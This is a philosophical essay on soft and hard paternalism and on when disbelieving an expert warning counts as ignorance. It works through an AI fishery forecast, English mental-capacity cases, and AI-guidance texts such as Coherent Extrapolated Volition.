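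OpenAI's rule is stricter than the rule for the officer at the bridge. Feinberg takes Mill to allow interference when there is a strong presumption that a person's uninformed choice would differ from his "eventual enlightened one". That is a prediction about what the person would decide, and OpenAI tells its models not to act on such predictions as if they were decisions. The stricter rule makes sense because a user may never find out that a model has acted on its own idea of what he wants, whereas the man on the bridge knows that someone has seized him and can argue, and Feinberg would give him a tribunal. The passage also warns models against deciding what future society should choose, so OpenAI's concern extends beyond individual users.

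This doesn't oblige a model to help with everything. OpenAI also sets firm safety limits, as Newsroom America reports, and a user can still go ahead without the model's help. But on Groll's account, Rob wrongs Fatima if he refuses to lend her his car purely for her own good, even though the car is his. A model that withholds help from a well-informed adult for the same reason is in much the same position.

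Anthropic takes a different approach in *Claude's Constitution* (2026). It wants its model Claude to have good values and be very good at its work, as a person can. Mowshowitz contrasts this emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action. Guidance based on character generally leaves more to a model's judgement in particular cases.

### A joke, a bluff and a lie

Suppose the man at the bridge hears the officer shout that it is about to collapse, takes the warning for a prank, and walks on laughing. He has heard and understood the warning. If hearing and understanding are enough, the officer should let him go, which is absurd.

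The natural reply is that he hasn't understood the warning, because he doesn't realise that it is one. The same is true of someone who hears a fire alarm and assumes it is a drill. Neither realises that somebody is seriously telling them about a danger, and the remedy is to make that plain. This reply seems right, and it doesn't require any change to the view.

A harder case is an islander who thinks the ministry doesn't believe its own 60% figure and published it to scare people into accepting smaller catches. Like the laughing man, he thinks the speaker doesn't mean it. If that counts as a failure to understand, so does much ordinary distrust of officials, and the view would permit nearly as much interference as the one it opposes. The best test of understanding is probably whether the hearer knows that someone is asking him to believe something. Unlike the laughing man, the islander knows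 this, so he has understood the warning and disbelieves it because he doubts the ministry's honesty.

Suppose a fishing company lies to the islanders, telling them that the AI's forecasts failed badly in neighbouring waters, and they vote to stay open because of the lie. This is an easy case for Taylor's account. The company is like the doctor who lied about the side effects. It set out to make the islanders' decision for them and succeeded, so a soft paternalist who steps in is not overruling a free choice.

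But a newspaper might have printed the same false story by mistake, like the doctor who honestly thought the drug had no side effects. Or an official might have known the story was false and not bothered to correct it, like the doctor with the incomplete list. In all these cases the islanders believe the same thing, vote the same way and stand to lose the same fish, but manipulation explains only the case of the deliberate lie. One can accept this, since a lie is a wrong that somebody should put right and an honest mistake isn't. But it is awkward for anyone who thought soft paternalism was about the chooser's state of mind.

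It is also unclear when a lie stops undermining a vote. Suppose the ministry proves that the company lied, and the islanders hear and understand the proof but go on trusting the company. By Taylor's test, their vote still results from the lie, so it is not their own. But the correction was itself a warning that they heard and understood. If the lie still undermines their vote, every vote with a lie in its history is open to challenge, and few election campaigns are free of lies. Someone who thinks that understanding is enough should probably say that a lie stops undermining a vote once somebody has answered it properly.

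Other cases involve neither misunderstanding nor manipulation. Betty, who refused cancer surgery because she felt well and would not trust a black doctor, did not take the diagnosis for a joke, and nobody lied to her. On this view the doctors must respect her refusal, and many people would accept that, however bad her reasons are. The view is much harder to accept when a man at a window believes that he will float to the ground. He has heard about gravity and understood what he heard, but almost anyone would still stop him. A defender of the view could say that a man who believes this must be out of his mind, and therefore not competent to choose. But that would be judging him incompetent because he rejects what everyone else knows, and the view requires only understanding in order to avoid judging people on that basis.

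## The view that the line between soft and hard paternalism fails

Some philosophers doubt that soft paternalists can explain why they may hold back the man at the window for disbelieving a known fact but may not hold back everyone else who disbelieves an expert. They conclude that the distinction between soft and hard paternalism cannot settle when interference is right, though they disagree sharply about what should replace it.

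### The collapse argument

The argument against the distinction has six steps.

1. Soft paternalism permits interference with a choice that rests on ignorance of a fact, if knowing the fact would have changed the choice.
2. Suppose that anyone who disbelieves a reliable expert about a fact is ignorant of it.
3. Then soft paternalism protects a choice that the expert thinks harmful only if the chooser agrees with the expert on every fact that could change it.
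4. What a person will later regret, and what he would choose if he understood more, are also matters of fact, and an expert can forecast them.
5. So a person who rejects such a forecast is ignorant too, even if his quarrel with the expert began as one about values.
6. Soft paternalism therefore permits whatever hard paternalism permits, as long as an expert forecasts that the chooser would come round.

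After the first three steps, the state would have to respect only the islanders who accept the AI's 60% forecast and keep fishing because they value that way of life.

Steps 4 and 5 also apply to many of these people. They put the loss from closing at 70 and the expected loss from staying open at 60. Suppose the AI has studied other villages that gave up fishing, and forecasts that within five years of a closure most islanders will put the loss from closing at only 40. An islander who believed this might well vote to close. If he answers that the AI doesn't know his village, he has disbelieved a reliable forecaster about something that would have changed his vote, so by step 2 he is ignorant.

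Soft paternalism has some defence here. Arneson points out that whether a choice is voluntary depends on its quality when the person makes it, so later regret can't make it involuntary. He imagines young adults who take up smoking because it suits their self-image, knowing that older smokers tend to regret starting. On Feinberg's principles, the young may decide for their older selves. Similarly, an islander can say that he may feel differently in five years but is voting on what he cares about now. The collapse argument doesn't apply to him, because he accepts the forecast. It does apply to a neighbour who is sure he won't change his mind, but who would vote to close if he expected to.

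Values can also depend on facts in a way unrelated to regret. Arneson notes that a desire may persist only because of a false belief, and that a choice made from such a desire can then fail Feinberg's test. An islander might treasure the fishing life because he thinks his grandchildren will want it. If the AI forecasts that nearly all of them will leave the island whatever happens to the fishery, and he dismisses the forecast, then according to the collapse argument even his love of fishing is a product of ignorance.

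### "You would agree if you understood"

Unlike a forecast of regret, a forecast of what someone would think if they understood more may be impossible to check, because they may never gain that understanding.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a proposal for what a superintelligent AI should aim at, Yudkowsky (2004) separates a person's decision from his "volition", which is roughly what he would want if he knew more. In one example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses wrongly and asks for box A. That is his decision, but his volition is for box B, where the diamond is.

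Fred's volition is easy to work out because he would change his mind as soon as he learned where the diamond was. Other cases are harder, and Yudkowsky calls this difficulty "distance". At a short distance, the person would readily agree if someone explained. At a medium distance, he would need extended education and argument before the answer became obvious. At a long distance, his present self would find the answer incomprehensible.

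Suppose the government claims that the disbelieving islanders would accept the 60% if they saw the AI's record. This is easy to test by showing them the record. If they still say 27%, the claim was wrong. But the government can then claim that they would agree after studying fish stocks for a month, and if that fails, that they would agree after a degree in statistics, or if they were cleverer. The islanders may deny each claim, but under step 2 each denial counts as more ignorance. Agreeing doesn't help them either, since a voter who accepts that he would vote differently if he understood more has admitted that he doesn't understand enough. The government can keep adding conditions with no natural end, and its claims become harder to test as it does.

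Yudkowsky sees the danger, at least between human beings. He thinks a helpful person should not act on a guess about a friend's volition beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. If the friend says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". His reasons are that people are bad at working out what others would want, and too inclined to run their lives for their own good.

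Yudkowsky does not extend this rule to an AI of vastly greater power. If a genie explains why a wish is dangerous, then grants it because Fred indignantly orders it to stop arguing, Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between that and shooting Fred. His reasons for restraint between humans are weaker for a forecaster that predicts very well and has no urge to meddle. But the island's AI earned its reputation with forecasts about fish, which doesn't show that it can tell what the islanders would think after a year of study.

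The full proposal applies the idea to humanity. The AI would act on what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people they wished to be, as far as their wishes then agreed. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* strengthens the first condition, so that people would know everything the AI knew. By that standard, a disagreement that comes from the AI having more information would not count. As safeguards, Yudkowsky says that a young AI should ask a programmer or shut down, rather than guess, if people's volitions are too unpredictable or contradictory, and that the system should replace itself or stop if the improved people would not want it. He also suggests that the AI should need much less agreement to prevent something than to steer people towards a particular future, although he leaves open whether the first version should include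 this rule. But present-day people's objections still count mainly as evidence of what their better-informed selves would say.

### The motorcyclist's safety course

Another argument against the distinction does not depend on experts. Cohen's review of *In Our Best Interest* (2018), a defence of paternalism by the philosopher Jason Hanna, describes Hanna's objection to one of Feinberg's examples. Feinberg thought that a law requiring motorcyclists to wear helmets was hard paternalism and therefore wrong. But he thought the state could require them to take a safety course and then let them decide whether to wear a helmet, because the course would make their choice voluntary enough.

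Hanna asks what could justify the course for a rider who doesn't want it. If the justification is that the course is good for him, the state is already promoting his interests against his wishes, and paternalism is not especially objectionable. If that is not enough to justify the course, the course is itself hard paternalism, because it takes away his freedom to decide the conditions under which he chooses. A compulsory briefing before the island vote would face the same objection.

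A soft paternalist could reply that the course is a way of finding out what the rider knows, much as the officer holds the man at the bridge long enough to ask. This is a good reply when there is real doubt about the rider's knowledge. It doesn't help with a rider who says he has never looked at the accident figures and would rather not, because he is certainly ignorant and has chosen to be.

Hanna argues that soft paternalism permits either too much interference or too little when people are responsible for their own ignorance. Suppose the ministry posts the forecast to every house, and some islanders throw the envelope away unopened because they are tired of letters from the ministry. If the state may still step in because they are ignorant, it may also step in when a patient asks not to hear the odds before an operation, or when a hiker sets out without checking the weather, and few soft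 paternalists want that. If the islanders lose this protection because their ignorance is their own fault, then the officer must also let a man fall from the bridge if he was too lazy to read the sign.

One compromise is to interfere with self-inflicted ignorance only when the harm is grave. The officer could then stop the lazy man, and the doctor could leave the patient alone. This fits Feinberg's rule that the standard for a voluntary choice rises with the harm. But the man and the patient are equally responsible for what they don't know, so their cases differ only in the size of the harm, which is what hard paternalists say matters.

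Hanna also questions Mill's reason for seizing the man, which is that he does not want to fall into the river. A climber who knows exactly how dangerous a route is doesn't want to fall either. She accepts a risk of falling, which is different from choosing to fall. If not wanting the harm justifies stopping the man when he is ignorant, it should also justify stopping her. Hanna concludes that ignorance makes no difference in itself, so if it is right to stop an ill-informed choice, it is right to stop a similar informed one, provided that doing so brings about as much good.

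The natural reply is that the climber has accepted the risk and the man on the bridge has not, because he doesn't know about it. That seems enough to save the original example. It helps less with the islanders at 27%, who accepted a risk, but perhaps a smaller one than they face.

### A careful mistake

Grill (2010), in *Anti-paternalism and Invalidation of Reasons*, adapts Mill's bridge example to this kind of mistake. A woman about to cross is calm, intelligent and attentive, wants to live, and knows as much about the bridge's condition as the people watching her. She has concluded that it will hold. The watchers have thought about it more thoroughly and firmly believe that it won't. Her choice is highly voluntary by Feinberg's criteria, since a single slip in a careful judgement is a small defect. A principle that protects voluntary choices therefore seems to require the watchers to let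 her cross. Grill finds this unreasonable and thinks they should stop her, because otherwise she will most probably die.

He thinks opponents of paternalism are wrong to treat a person's own good as an "invalid" reason for interfering, one that has no weight once her choice is voluntary enough. He would weigh it against her liberty. Her liberty would often outweigh it, but not when she faces a near-certain death that onlookers could easily prevent.

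Feinberg could answer that the threshold for a voluntary choice is very high when death is at stake, so that even a small slip makes the choice involuntary. This gives the result Grill wants, but a threshold so high that even the most careful people fail to meet it hardly tests whether a choice is their own. It raises the suspicion that soft paternalists first decide which choices are too harmful to allow and then find a defect in them, which would make their view hard paternalism in disguise.

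Arneson supports the charge with the example of a law that makes people wear bright red in the woods during hunting season. Feinberg can defend the law because it protects people who would otherwise go out in dull clothes without thinking of the hunters. It also restricts people who would knowingly take the risk, but only as a side effect. Arneson then supposes that everyone knows the danger and that only people who chose to run the risk would be hurt. The law still seems sensible to him, which suggests that its purpose was always to prevent the harm. By Feinberg's reasoning, a government could close the fishery to protect the few islanders who never heard the forecast, and call the effect on everyone else a side effect.

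Feinberg does not always reason this way. Arneson describes Tom, a sane young man who wants to die because of an ordinary disappointment, though he knows he would get over it. Feinberg's principles imply that others may not use force to stop him. Arneson thinks this result is badly wrong, but he credits Feinberg with accepting such implications instead of redefining "voluntary" to avoid them. Tom's case is also a problem for the collapse argument. Because Tom agrees with every forecast about himself, hard paternalism permits interfering with him and soft paternalism does not, even if all disbelief is ignorance.

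### Interfering when it does enough good

Anyone who gives up the distinction has to say what should replace it. One answer is to accept hard paternalism and ask in each case whether interference does enough good.

In *Against Autonomy* (2013), the philosopher Sarah Conly argues that the line between soft and hard paternalism fails, using the example of a man who is about to drink anti-freeze because he thinks it is a sports drink. She would tell him what it is, and if he refused to believe her, she would grab his arm. She thinks many ordinary situations are essentially the same, and that laws should save people from gravely bad choices that result from errors in thinking. Her proposals include a ban on cigarettes.

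Conly doubts that anyone can give a neutral account of what being informed means. Perhaps a motorcyclist is informed once he has the facts, or perhaps he must also "appreciate" them by vividly imagining life after a serious injury. Most people fall in between and only "sort of know" the risks they run. Since she finds only differences of degree, she concludes that whether paternalism is permissible depends only on the benefits and drawbacks of interfering.

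That conclusion goes further than the argument supports. Feinberg already treats voluntariness as a matter of degree, and a distinction, such as the one between children and adults, can be important without a sharp boundary. Her anti-freeze example, like the arsenic one, is also a poor guide to cases where people reject a forecast, because the benefit of interfering is itself in dispute there.

Conly wants paternalistic laws to help people "end up where we want to be", so her calculation for the island would use the islanders' own goals. If the AI is right, those who disbelieve it would lose 30 from closing the fishery and avoid an expected loss of 60. She would favour closure if the resentment, policing and other burdens of overruling them came to less than the difference of 30. She would reach the same verdict about voters who had never heard the forecast or had misunderstood it, unless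 telling or teaching them would work as well. Voters who place the full value on the fishing life would lose 70 to avoid an expected loss of 60, so she would have to leave them alone. Her hard paternalism therefore leads to much the same policy here as soft paternalism does if disbelief is ignorance. The main difference is that she can admit she is overruling a choice.

According to Cohen, Hanna thinks interference is permissible whenever it serves a person's best interests, all things considered, and wrongs nobody else. On this view, the islanders' reason for rejecting the forecast matters only if it affects how much good a closure would do them. Hanna also denies that such interference must insult anyone, since a paternalist can accept that people are able to form their own idea of a good life and doubt only that they will reliably act prudently.

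Arneson is readier to question people's values, because he thinks some lives are better than others regardless of what the person living them wants. He accepts a right to run one's own life, but not an absolute one. A seat belt law barely limits that right, while a government that dictated every choice according to one religion would destroy it. Closing the fishery would fall between the two, so he would need a large benefit to justify it. He also thinks that opposing paternalism favours people who choose well, who rarely need protecting, at the expense of people who choose badly, who are often worse off already. On the island, the people with the most to lose if the vote stands may be the worst judges of the forecast.

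### Leaving even the ignorant alone

Giving up the distinction can also lead to the opposite conclusion. Arneson describes hard antipaternalism, which he does not hold but thinks Feinberg dismissed too quickly. It forbids interference with any competent adult who acts freely and wrongs nobody else, however little he knows. One argument for it is that a person's ill-considered choices can still be entirely his own. Someone who races his car down a foggy road on impulse may be acting in character and stand by the choice even if it ends badly.

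Another argument starts from Feinberg's comparison of a person's authority over his own life to a nation's sovereignty over its territory. Arneson replies that a nation is sovereign even when it bases its policies on delusions. Nobody thinks the United States could send troops to stop Mexico's government from adopting domestic policies based on demonstrably false claims without violating Mexico's right to govern itself. If national sovereignty doesn't depend on being well informed, it is hard to see why personal sovereignty should.

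A hard antipaternalist would let the islanders fish in all four cases, even if the ministry never published the forecast. He could urge the ministry to publish it, but he could not support closing the fishery while the islanders found out. This is probably the right rule for a foreign government, but the Mexican example does not show what the islanders' own government may do. Applied to individuals, the rule would prevent the officer from seizing the man on the bridge and let the man with the arsenic eat his eggs, which almost nobody would accept.

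### The freedom to fail

Cohen finds Hanna's book compelling but thinks it overlooks a reasonable kind of person, an idea he takes from the philosopher William Glod. This person does not want her choices to turn out badly, but she would rather be free to fail by her own decisions than live under an arrangement that stops her from making them. This preference is part of her idea of a good life. If she smokes, she may want to stop and still prefer a world in which she can smoke and suffer for it. Others may try to persuade her, but they may not force her for her own good.

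Hard paternalists can accept this preference as one more value to weigh. By the AI's forecast, closing the fishery would save the disbelieving islanders an expected 30. Closure would still be bad for them if they value making the decision themselves at 40, but good for them if they value it at 10. Cohen offers the person a stronger reply, that benefits she hasn't consented to should not count at all when others decide what they may do to her. He concedes that this could undermine the paternalistic case for many accepted laws, such as those on prescription drugs and compulsory saving for retirement.

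The stronger reply has trouble with the careful woman on the bridge. She thinks the bridge will hold, but she would very likely want the watchers to stop her if she were wrong. The reply works better for someone who would not want to be stopped even then. That preference does not depend on whether the bridge will hold, so the experts' better judgement about the bridge is no evidence against it.

The islanders could vote on the same question: if the chance of collapse really is 60%, should the fishery still stay open because they chose it? Those who vote yes have a claim to keep fishing even if they are wrong about the fish. The government may forecast that they will regret this vote too, but they can accept that forecast and still vote yes. Those who vote no agree that someone should stop them if they are wrong about the risk, so they disagree with the government only about whether they are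 wrong.

Some islanders may refuse to answer. Yudkowsky imagines a stubborn Fred who refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B or discuss what should happen if he is mistaken, but who would still be indignant to find box A empty. He calls this Fred's volition "muddled". An islander might likewise dismiss the forecast, refuse to say what should happen if it is right, and still blame the ministry after a collapse. The government would then have very little to respect except that islander's vote.

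## The view that rejection is evidence which can be rebutted

On a middle view, disbelief may be a sign that someone hasn't taken a warning in, but it isn't always, so anyone who wants to interfere has to look for further evidence. The two fixed views described so far either always treat people who understand a warning but don't believe it as ignorant, or never do. English judges settled on the middle view in 2024, in the case of a dying 19-year-old, after following a stricter rule for seventeen years.

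### Sudiksha Thirumalesh

By August 2023 Sudiksha Thirumalesh had spent a year in intensive care in Birmingham with an incurable disease of the mitochondria, the parts of cells that release energy. She depended on a ventilator and had dialysis every other day, but she was fully conscious and spoke through a voice box, according to the Court of Appeal's *Thirumalesh Chellamal Hemachandran v Sudiksha Thirumalesh (Deceased)* (2024). Her doctors thought she had days or weeks to live, and wanted to stop the dialysis and keep her comfortable with palliative care. Sudiksha wanted to stay alive for an experimental treatment in North America, and said she wanted to "die trying to live".

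She knew her disease was progressive and might eventually kill her. Wilkinson, Moore and Wellesley add in *Court rules that patients have a right to disbelieve doctors* that she put her chances of recovery at no more than 50%. But she didn't believe she was about to die. She had defied her doctors' expectations before, had survived two crises that July, and blamed her decline on the after-effects of Covid.

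English law presumes that adults have the capacity to make their own decisions. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, a person lacks capacity only if, because of an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain, she can't understand, retain, or use or weigh the relevant information, or can't communicate her decision. Whoever says that she lacks capacity must show that this is more likely than not, and an unwise decision alone is not enough.

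The hospital asked the Court of Protection, which decides for adults who lack capacity, to rule that Sudiksha lacked it, and Mrs Justice Roberts agreed. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *When does disbelieving your doctor shade into incapacity?* recounts her reasoning that a patient who doesn't believe what her doctors tell her cannot use or weigh it. In Roberts's view, someone who makes an unwise decision weighs the right information badly, whereas Sudiksha never weighed it at all. Roberts added that courts must be more careful when the disputed fact is less certain, so even her strict rule would have applied only weakly to a 60% forecast.

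Roberts also had to find an impairment, although no doctor had diagnosed a mental illness or brain damage. She inferred one from the trauma of a year in intensive care, the fear of death, and Sudiksha's inability to accept her prognosis. The Official Solicitor, who represented Sudiksha, objected that this was circular, because the hospital was using the same disbelief to prove both that she couldn't decide and that something was wrong with her mind. Roberts answered that she had relied on a year's evidence of distress. That is partly fair, but her inference still rested in part on Sudiksha's refusal to accept the prognosis.

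The rule that Roberts followed came from *Re MM*, a 2007 case. Bartlett's *Capacity, Best Interests and Sex* describes the woman in the case as having schizophrenia and a moderate learning disability, and says her partner had been violent towards her. The judge, Mr Justice Munby, held that someone who doesn't believe a piece of information doesn't really understand it. In the same judgment he warned against overprotection, asking what good it is to make someone safer "if it merely makes them miserable". But other judges took up his remark about belief. In *Leicester City Council v MPZ*, a 2019 case reported by 39 Essex Chambers, the expert accepted that a person who disbelieves something objectively true decides on a wrong premise. Feinberg had said much the same of Roe, the patient who denied that drug X would harm him.

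In July 2024 the Court of Appeal overturned the ruling. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Belief and mental capacity* reproduces the main passages, in which Lady Justice King traced the rule to Munby's misreading of a 1997 judgment. That judgment said only that a lack of belief *may* indicate a lack of capacity. King concluded that an absence of belief "may but not inevitably will" lead a court to find that someone can't make the decision. She also argued that a separate test of belief would be useless if it meant the same as the words of the Act and wrong if it meant something more.

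That is an argument about a statute, and a philosopher who thinks disbelief is ignorance needn't accept it. But the hospital's own lawyer gave up the strict rule during the hearing, and the case shows why it was dangerous. By the time Roberts ruled, both psychiatrists who had reported on Sudiksha thought she had capacity. She had at first refused to speak to one of them, who concluded from the papers that she lacked it, but he changed his mind once he met her. The rule made what he learned at that meeting almost irrelevant. King didn't decide whether Sudiksha would have passed the correct test, but she held that Roberts had not given good enough reasons for rejecting the experts' view, and set aside the declaration, which Roberts had made five weeks before Sudiksha died.

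### Disbelief in later cases

The case that follows the judgment most closely is the Court of Protection's *CT (Capacity), Re* (2025). CT, a man in his fifties who had suffered a head injury as a child, was in hospital and would be homeless if he left. A judge found that he lacked the capacity to decide where to live because he couldn't weigh the fact that he had mental impairments. Mrs Justice Theis allowed the appeal. If a person must recognise his impairment to count as able to decide, and the impairment is what stops him recognising it, almost anyone with an impairment will fail. The charity Mind warned that agreement with the assessors could become an unofficial requirement for capacity, and Theis told assessors to beware of "pathologising disagreements". Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity, insight and professional cultures* concludes that neither disbelief nor a lack of insight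 is a shortcut to a finding of incapacity.

Judges still overrule some patients who reject medical advice. *Blackpool Teaching Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust v GWS and others (Capacity)* (2025), a Court of Protection case, concerned an 18-year-old who had damaged his bladder with ketamine. The stents that kept his kidneys draining were overdue for replacement. He agreed to the operation, but only if he could leave hospital first or immediately afterwards. His surgeon explained that the stents might block without any symptoms, which would leave about two days to save his kidneys. GWS answered that he felt fine and would take responsibility. The judge, Theis, accepted that ignoring medical advice does not by itself show incapacity. But she found, on a fine balance, that he stopped engaging whenever this risk came up, and she authorised the operation. She said that acknowledging the extra risk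 and choosing to run it would have shown that he was weighing it.

The other patient, in the Court of Protection's *BV (Medical Treatment) (Renal Cancer; Nephrectomy), Re* (2025), was a 64-year-old man with a learning disability and autism. He had a kidney tumour that was 95% likely to be cancer, and he refused surgery, partly because he mistakenly believed he had lived with untreated cancer for over thirty years. He dismissed the medical records that showed otherwise. The judge, David Rees, found that he couldn't use or weigh the information and authorised the operation, which went well.

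Of these two findings, the one about BV rests on better evidence. Doctors could establish that his belief about the earlier cancer was false without relying on the prognosis he rejected for his kidney tumour. The finding about GWS rests partly on the conflict between his wish to live and his choice, and the hospital had argued that the court should consider the outcome of his decision in this case. Theis said that she was guarding against reasoning from the outcome. But the jointly instructed psychiatrist thought, by a fine margin, that GWS had capacity, and he expected his colleagues to split evenly.

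This law would not let anyone overrule the islanders, since nobody claims they have an impairment. The Act's test is also whether a person is *able* to understand a warning, while a soft paternalist asks whether she has in fact understood it. The law is relevant to the islanders only because it treats disbelief as a reason to inquire further.

### Who has to prove it

Feinberg had proposed something similar half a century earlier. He concedes that a calm, competent and informed adult might choose any act. So when someone does something that looks plainly self-destructive, the only grounds for doubting that he is really choosing it are statistical. Feinberg calls this doubt a presumption because evidence can overturn it. He first expects the man with the axe to prove to a tribunal that he is calm, competent and free. He then admits that this may be too much to ask, and requires only that the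 evidence come "from some source or other", which might be the tribunal's own inquiries. He holds that a stronger presumption calls for a more careful procedure and stricter standards of evidence.

The Act starts from the opposite presumption, so if an inquiry finds little evidence either way, the patient under the Act goes free, whereas Feinberg's man stays under restraint. For a people that rejects a forecast, the choice of presumption may matter more than any other detail of the procedure, because evidence about what voters understood is likely to be thin.

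Under the middle view, the disbelieving Roe would also get a hearing on whether he had understood what Dr. Doe told him. Feinberg never offered him one.

### How much a rejection shows

How strongly a rejection suggests ignorance depends on how often ignorant and informed people reject the warning. Bayes' rule gives the relation:

odds of ignorance after a rejection = odds of ignorance before it × (chance that an ignorant person rejects ÷ chance that an informed person rejects)

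"Ignorant" here has the narrow sense that nobody disputes, so people who understood the warning and didn't believe it count as informed.

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 islanders are ignorant in this sense, perhaps because the ministry's letter was badly written. If 80% of the ignorant and 60% of the 700 informed islanders reject the forecast, there are 240 ignorant rejecters and 420 informed ones. The ignorant are then 36% of all rejecters, only slightly more than the 30% the government could have assumed before it knew how anyone had voted. If instead only 10% of the informed reject the forecast, there are 70 informed rejecters, and the ignorant are 77% of all rejecters.

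| Ignorant people who reject | Informed people who reject | Chance that a rejecter is ignorant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 60% | 36% |
| 80% | 10% | 77% |
| 40% | 60% | 22% |

In the last row, a rejection is evidence of knowledge. This could happen if islanders who know little about fishing tend to trust the AI, while those who know the water tend not to.

A tribunal using the English standard of proof would need the probability of ignorance to be above 50%. If 30% of people are ignorant and 80% of them reject the forecast, the rejection alone meets that standard only if fewer than about 34% of informed people reject it too. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the rejection rate among informed people, which the ballot doesn't show.

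A government that trusts its AI may take for granted what the islanders dispute. It reasons that the forecast is right and that informed people believe what is right, so hardly any informed person would reject it. The government may go further and refuse to call anyone informed who still rejects the forecast after a full explanation. The chance that an informed person rejects it is then zero by definition, so the odds that a rejecter is ignorant become infinite and every rejecter is certainly ignorant. This repeats the collapse argument, with a definition turning disbelief into ignorance.

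To find the number, the government could choose a few hundred islanders at random, explain the forecast and the AI's record to them, check that they can explain both back, and ask how they would vote. If 60% of them still want to keep fishing, the first row applies, however good the AI is.

### Not using the disagreement against itself

In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* (2011), the philosopher David Christensen defends a general principle that explains what is wrong with the government's reasoning. The principle is that when you assess how reliable someone else is on a disputed question, you shouldn't rely on the reasoning behind your own answer. Otherwise you could dismiss anyone who disagreed with you, however able, simply because they disagreed.

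His best-known example, from *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), is a restaurant bill. Five friends agree to split it equally and add a 20% tip. One of them works out that each person owes $43. Another, who is just as good at sums, gets $45. Christensen thinks that she should become much less confident in her answer, because for all she knows she made the mistake herself. She can't fairly reason that the answer is $43, he said $45, and so he must be wrong.

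The corresponding rule for soft paternalism is an independence condition, which requires that evidence of people's ignorance come from something other than their disagreement with the expert. A government breaks this rule if it concludes that people can't have understood because they put the chance at 27% and the expert puts it at 60%. The experiment with the random sample satisfies the rule because it shows, without assuming that the forecast is right, how often informed people reject it. The government may then count an islander's rejection as some evidence about whether she is ignorant.

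Christensen's principle has critics, including the philosopher Thomas Kelly, who argued in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005) that someone who has reasoned correctly from the evidence need not give ground just because an equally able person got a different answer. If the evidence does support the AI's 60%, Kelly's argument gives the AI good grounds to think that the islanders are wrong, but not that they didn't understand the letter. An expert can stay fully confident in her answer and still lack evidence about what another person was thinking. So the independence condition for soft paternalism may survive even if Christensen is wrong about disagreement in general.

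Christensen also considers a version of the dinner in which the friend says that each person owes $450, which is more than the entire bill. The diner can reasonably conclude from this answer alone that something has gone wrong with her friend. This doesn't break the principle, because anyone can see, without relying on the disputed arithmetic, that a fifth of a bill can't be larger than the bill. Christensen adds that she knows she isn't joking or drunk, and can't be as sure about her friend.

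A few rejections are like the $450 answer. If an islander says that the fishery has a 5% chance of collapsing within a year and a 1% chance of collapsing within ten, he is mistaken whatever happens to the fish, because a collapse within a year is also a collapse within ten. An islander is also mistaken if he says that the stock has never been healthier when his own logbook shows catches falling by nine-tenths. In both cases, something the islander himself accepts rules out his claim, just as the total on the bill rules out the $450 answer. A disagreement between an islander's estimate of 27% and the AI's 60% is much more like the one between $45 and $43.

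An answer isn't absurd just because it is far from the expert's. Suppose the AI's forecast is 99% and every experienced fisherman's is 1%. One side is badly wrong, but it could be the AI, perhaps because someone gave it catch figures in the wrong units. The woman at the restaurant can rule out being drunk, but a government can't rule out a similar fault in its AI until it has checked the system.

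### Tests that don't look at the verdict

The most direct test is to ask people to restate the warning in their own words. This would quickly identify islanders who think that a "collapse" is one bad season. Suppose that 90% of informed people and 20% of ignorant people pass, and that within each group, rejecters pass as often as everyone else. If an islander's rejection has put the probability that she is ignorant at 77%, passing lowers it to 43%. If it started at 36%, passing lowers it to 11% and failing raises it to 82%. A few minutes' conversation can therefore bring a 77% presumption of ignorance below 50%.

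The conversation has to cover the right point. According to Solicitors Journal's *London Borough of Camden v BW*, the Court of Protection decided in 2026 that an experienced psychiatrist's assessment was unreliable because he had never explored one consequence, the loss of her placement, with the woman he was assessing. The psychiatrist who found that GWS had capacity hadn't discussed the stent operation with him in any detail. With the islanders, the conversation should probably cover the size of the loss and whether the fish would come back.

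Asking a person what would change her mind is a better way to learn why she disbelieves a warning than repeating it. A fisherman might answer that he would believe the AI if the spring catch fell below a certain weight, or if its forecasts had come true in waters like his. BV had no such answer, since the records didn't change his mind. Wilkinson and colleagues draw a related distinction between someone who can't believe something and someone who could but chooses not to. They would count someone with delusions of persecution as unable, but not a vaccine sceptic who distrusts all health professionals. This distinction is hard to apply as it stands because people don't usually choose their beliefs. Asking what evidence would change someone's mind is a more practical version of it.

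This test can be unfair, because some people reason well but can't explain how. Islanders who accept the forecast but value the fishing life more highly may truthfully say that no news about fish would change their vote. Sudiksha might have struggled to name evidence that would have persuaded her to give up. Wilkinson and colleagues think that her beliefs expressed her desire to survive, and that values such as hope legitimately shape what people believe. Savulescu and Momeyer would presumably answer that hope is not evidence about a prognosis. Both can be right, in which case the test would reveal a flaw in her reasoning but wouldn't settle whether the flaw was serious enough to justify taking the decision from her.

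A tribunal can also ask whether someone has deceived the voters. NICE, which issues guidance to health services in England, tells staff to be aware that the person a patient chooses to support her decision may be coercing or unduly influencing her. On the island, the fishing company's lie about the AI's record would count, because records from neighbouring waters can expose it. But the deception must concern something the tribunal can check separately. If "misinformation" comes to mean anything that makes people doubt the forecast, the test is circular again.

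Finally, people can be asked again later. People who vote in a week of panic or anger may change their minds within a month, and assessors saw GWS within hours of a funeral. A change of mind is good evidence that the earlier choice was hasty. Keeping the same opinion is weaker evidence of understanding, since BV's false belief had apparently lasted for decades.

Some people will refuse to take part. *Presumption of capacity*, by Karim and Hurst, describes a 2025 ruling that refusing an assessment or holding strong views does not amount to incapacity, and that experts who work only from documents deserve limited weight. By the same reasoning, an islander who refuses to answer the tribunal's questionnaire has not failed it.

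Doctors rarely question the capacity of a patient who agrees with them. But in the first row of the table, 280 informed and 60 ignorant islanders accept the forecast, so about 18% of those who agree with the AI don't understand it. If a government tests only those who reject the forecast, it will correct mistakes in only one direction, and the result will shift towards the expert's view even if every test is fair.

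### The sliding scale

The tests measure degrees of understanding, so someone has to decide how much is enough. In *Deciding for Others* (1989), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argued that the standard for a competent decision should rise with the expected harm of acting on it, compared with the alternatives. A patient needs to understand very little to accept a safe, life-saving operation, but much more to refuse it.

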